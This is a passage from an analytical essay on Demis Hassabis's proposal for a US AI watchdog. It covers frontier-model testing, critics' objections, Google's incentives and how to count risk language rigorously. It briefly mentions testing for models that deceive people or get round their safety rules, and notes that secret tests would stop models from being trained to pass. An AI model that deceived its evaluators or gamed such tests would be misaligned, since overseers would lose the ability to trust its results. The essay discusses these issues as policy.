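1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was American or foreign, open or closed.
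2. Laboratories would let the body examine these models up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first.
3. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or getting round its safety rules. In time they would write their own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass.
4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.
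5. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

The last point goes well beyond his earlier statements on this list. But Hassabis did not explain what would trigger a slowdown, who would decide on it or how anyone would check that the laboratories had complied. Aaron Scher, a critic of the essay, doubted that the proposed body could verify or enforce a slowdown and called for an international treaty instead.

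Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, was glad that Hassabis had called this a pivotal moment but objected to the essay's line that "even the experts disagree". According to Soares, they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. A reader of the essay could easily think they disagree about jobs or economic growth.

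Soares is right about this. Hassabis had signed a statement about extinction three years earlier, but he did not use the word in the essay. He put a number on AGI's impact, "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed", but gave none for the danger. The economics writer Noah Smith worked out what that impact might mean for American living standards. They rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1970, so ten times that in a tenth of the time would be a fiftyfold rise in ten years, or growth of about 48% a year. Hassabis probably did not mean it so literally.

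He may have left out human extinction because mentioning it could lose him support. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, which until recently had wanted little regulation of AI, and hoped the watchdog would be running by the end of the year. But officials who don't know how large a danger is may see no reason to hurry. He was somewhat blunter in the interview, where he called AI-driven cyberattacks "warning shots" and said far worse capabilities could be in freely available models within 18 months.

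Soares also complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once tests showed a model was dangerous. This goes too far, since a model that failed the mandatory tests could not enter the American market. Eli Tyre raised a better objection about models that companies never release. If a laboratory built a very capable model and used it only to design the next one, the 30-day review would never begin, because there would be no release. DeepMind's researchers had called this feedback loop plausible in 2025, and Hassabis himself listed self-improving systems among the dangers.

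The plan also had advantages for Google. In June the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic had needed two and a half weeks to negotiate their release. Any large AI company would prefer known rules to sudden orders like that. The industry would pay for most of the new body, and Hassabis told Axios that being designated a frontier laboratory would be a "nice, prestige kind of asset". Google was also late with its most powerful model, so it had less to lose from a slowdown than companies that were ahead.

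Still, his wish for a slower approach predated 2026. At Stanford he said that if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research centre like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where the best scientists could criticise one another's work and try to understand each step. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime researchers could have used parts of the technology to make specialised tools like AlphaFold. Before OpenAI's founding in 2015, he had similarly hoped to bring the best researchers together in one project.

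He blamed the race on chatbots, which had turned AI into a valuable product that companies could improve with money and engineering. The companies were now in a "prisoners' dilemma", where all would be safer if everyone took their time, but any company that rushed would gain an advantage. At Stanford he explained this at length and said the public was right to be concerned. The essay has a shorter, less personal version of the argument and omits his admission that he would have preferred to wait.

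### Counting properly

These ten texts were picked by hand, so they can illustrate a change but not measure it. They also come from very different occasions. The 2026 conversation between Hassabis and Manyika, for example, was about AI and science, and its introduction describes Hassabis as someone who fundamentally "thinks of himself as a scientist". If the table had included that conversation instead of the Stanford talk, he would probably have seemed less concerned about the race.

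A full count would need a list of every post, talk, interview and set of accounts, made before anyone looked for a pattern. It would also need copies of the website from fixed dates, because companies often change their pages without notice. Researchers could then compare similar texts, such as Hassabis's speeches to general audiences in each year. At least two people who don't know what result to expect should label the sentences independently, with names and dates hidden where possible.

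Simple agreement between them would not be enough. Suppose each person labels 10 sentences out of 100 as being about danger, and they agree on 90 of the 100. That sounds good, but two people labelling at random at the same rate would agree on about 82, because most sentences are obviously not about danger. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

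A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is only moderate. In this example, the two people would have agreed on just five of the sentences about danger.

They would also need a rule for phrases like "safely and responsibly". The table does not count these as naming a danger, because they don't indicate what might go wrong. A looser rule would add the merger memo, the history page and perhaps the 2019 post to the texts that mention danger, and 2023 would then look much less like a turning point.
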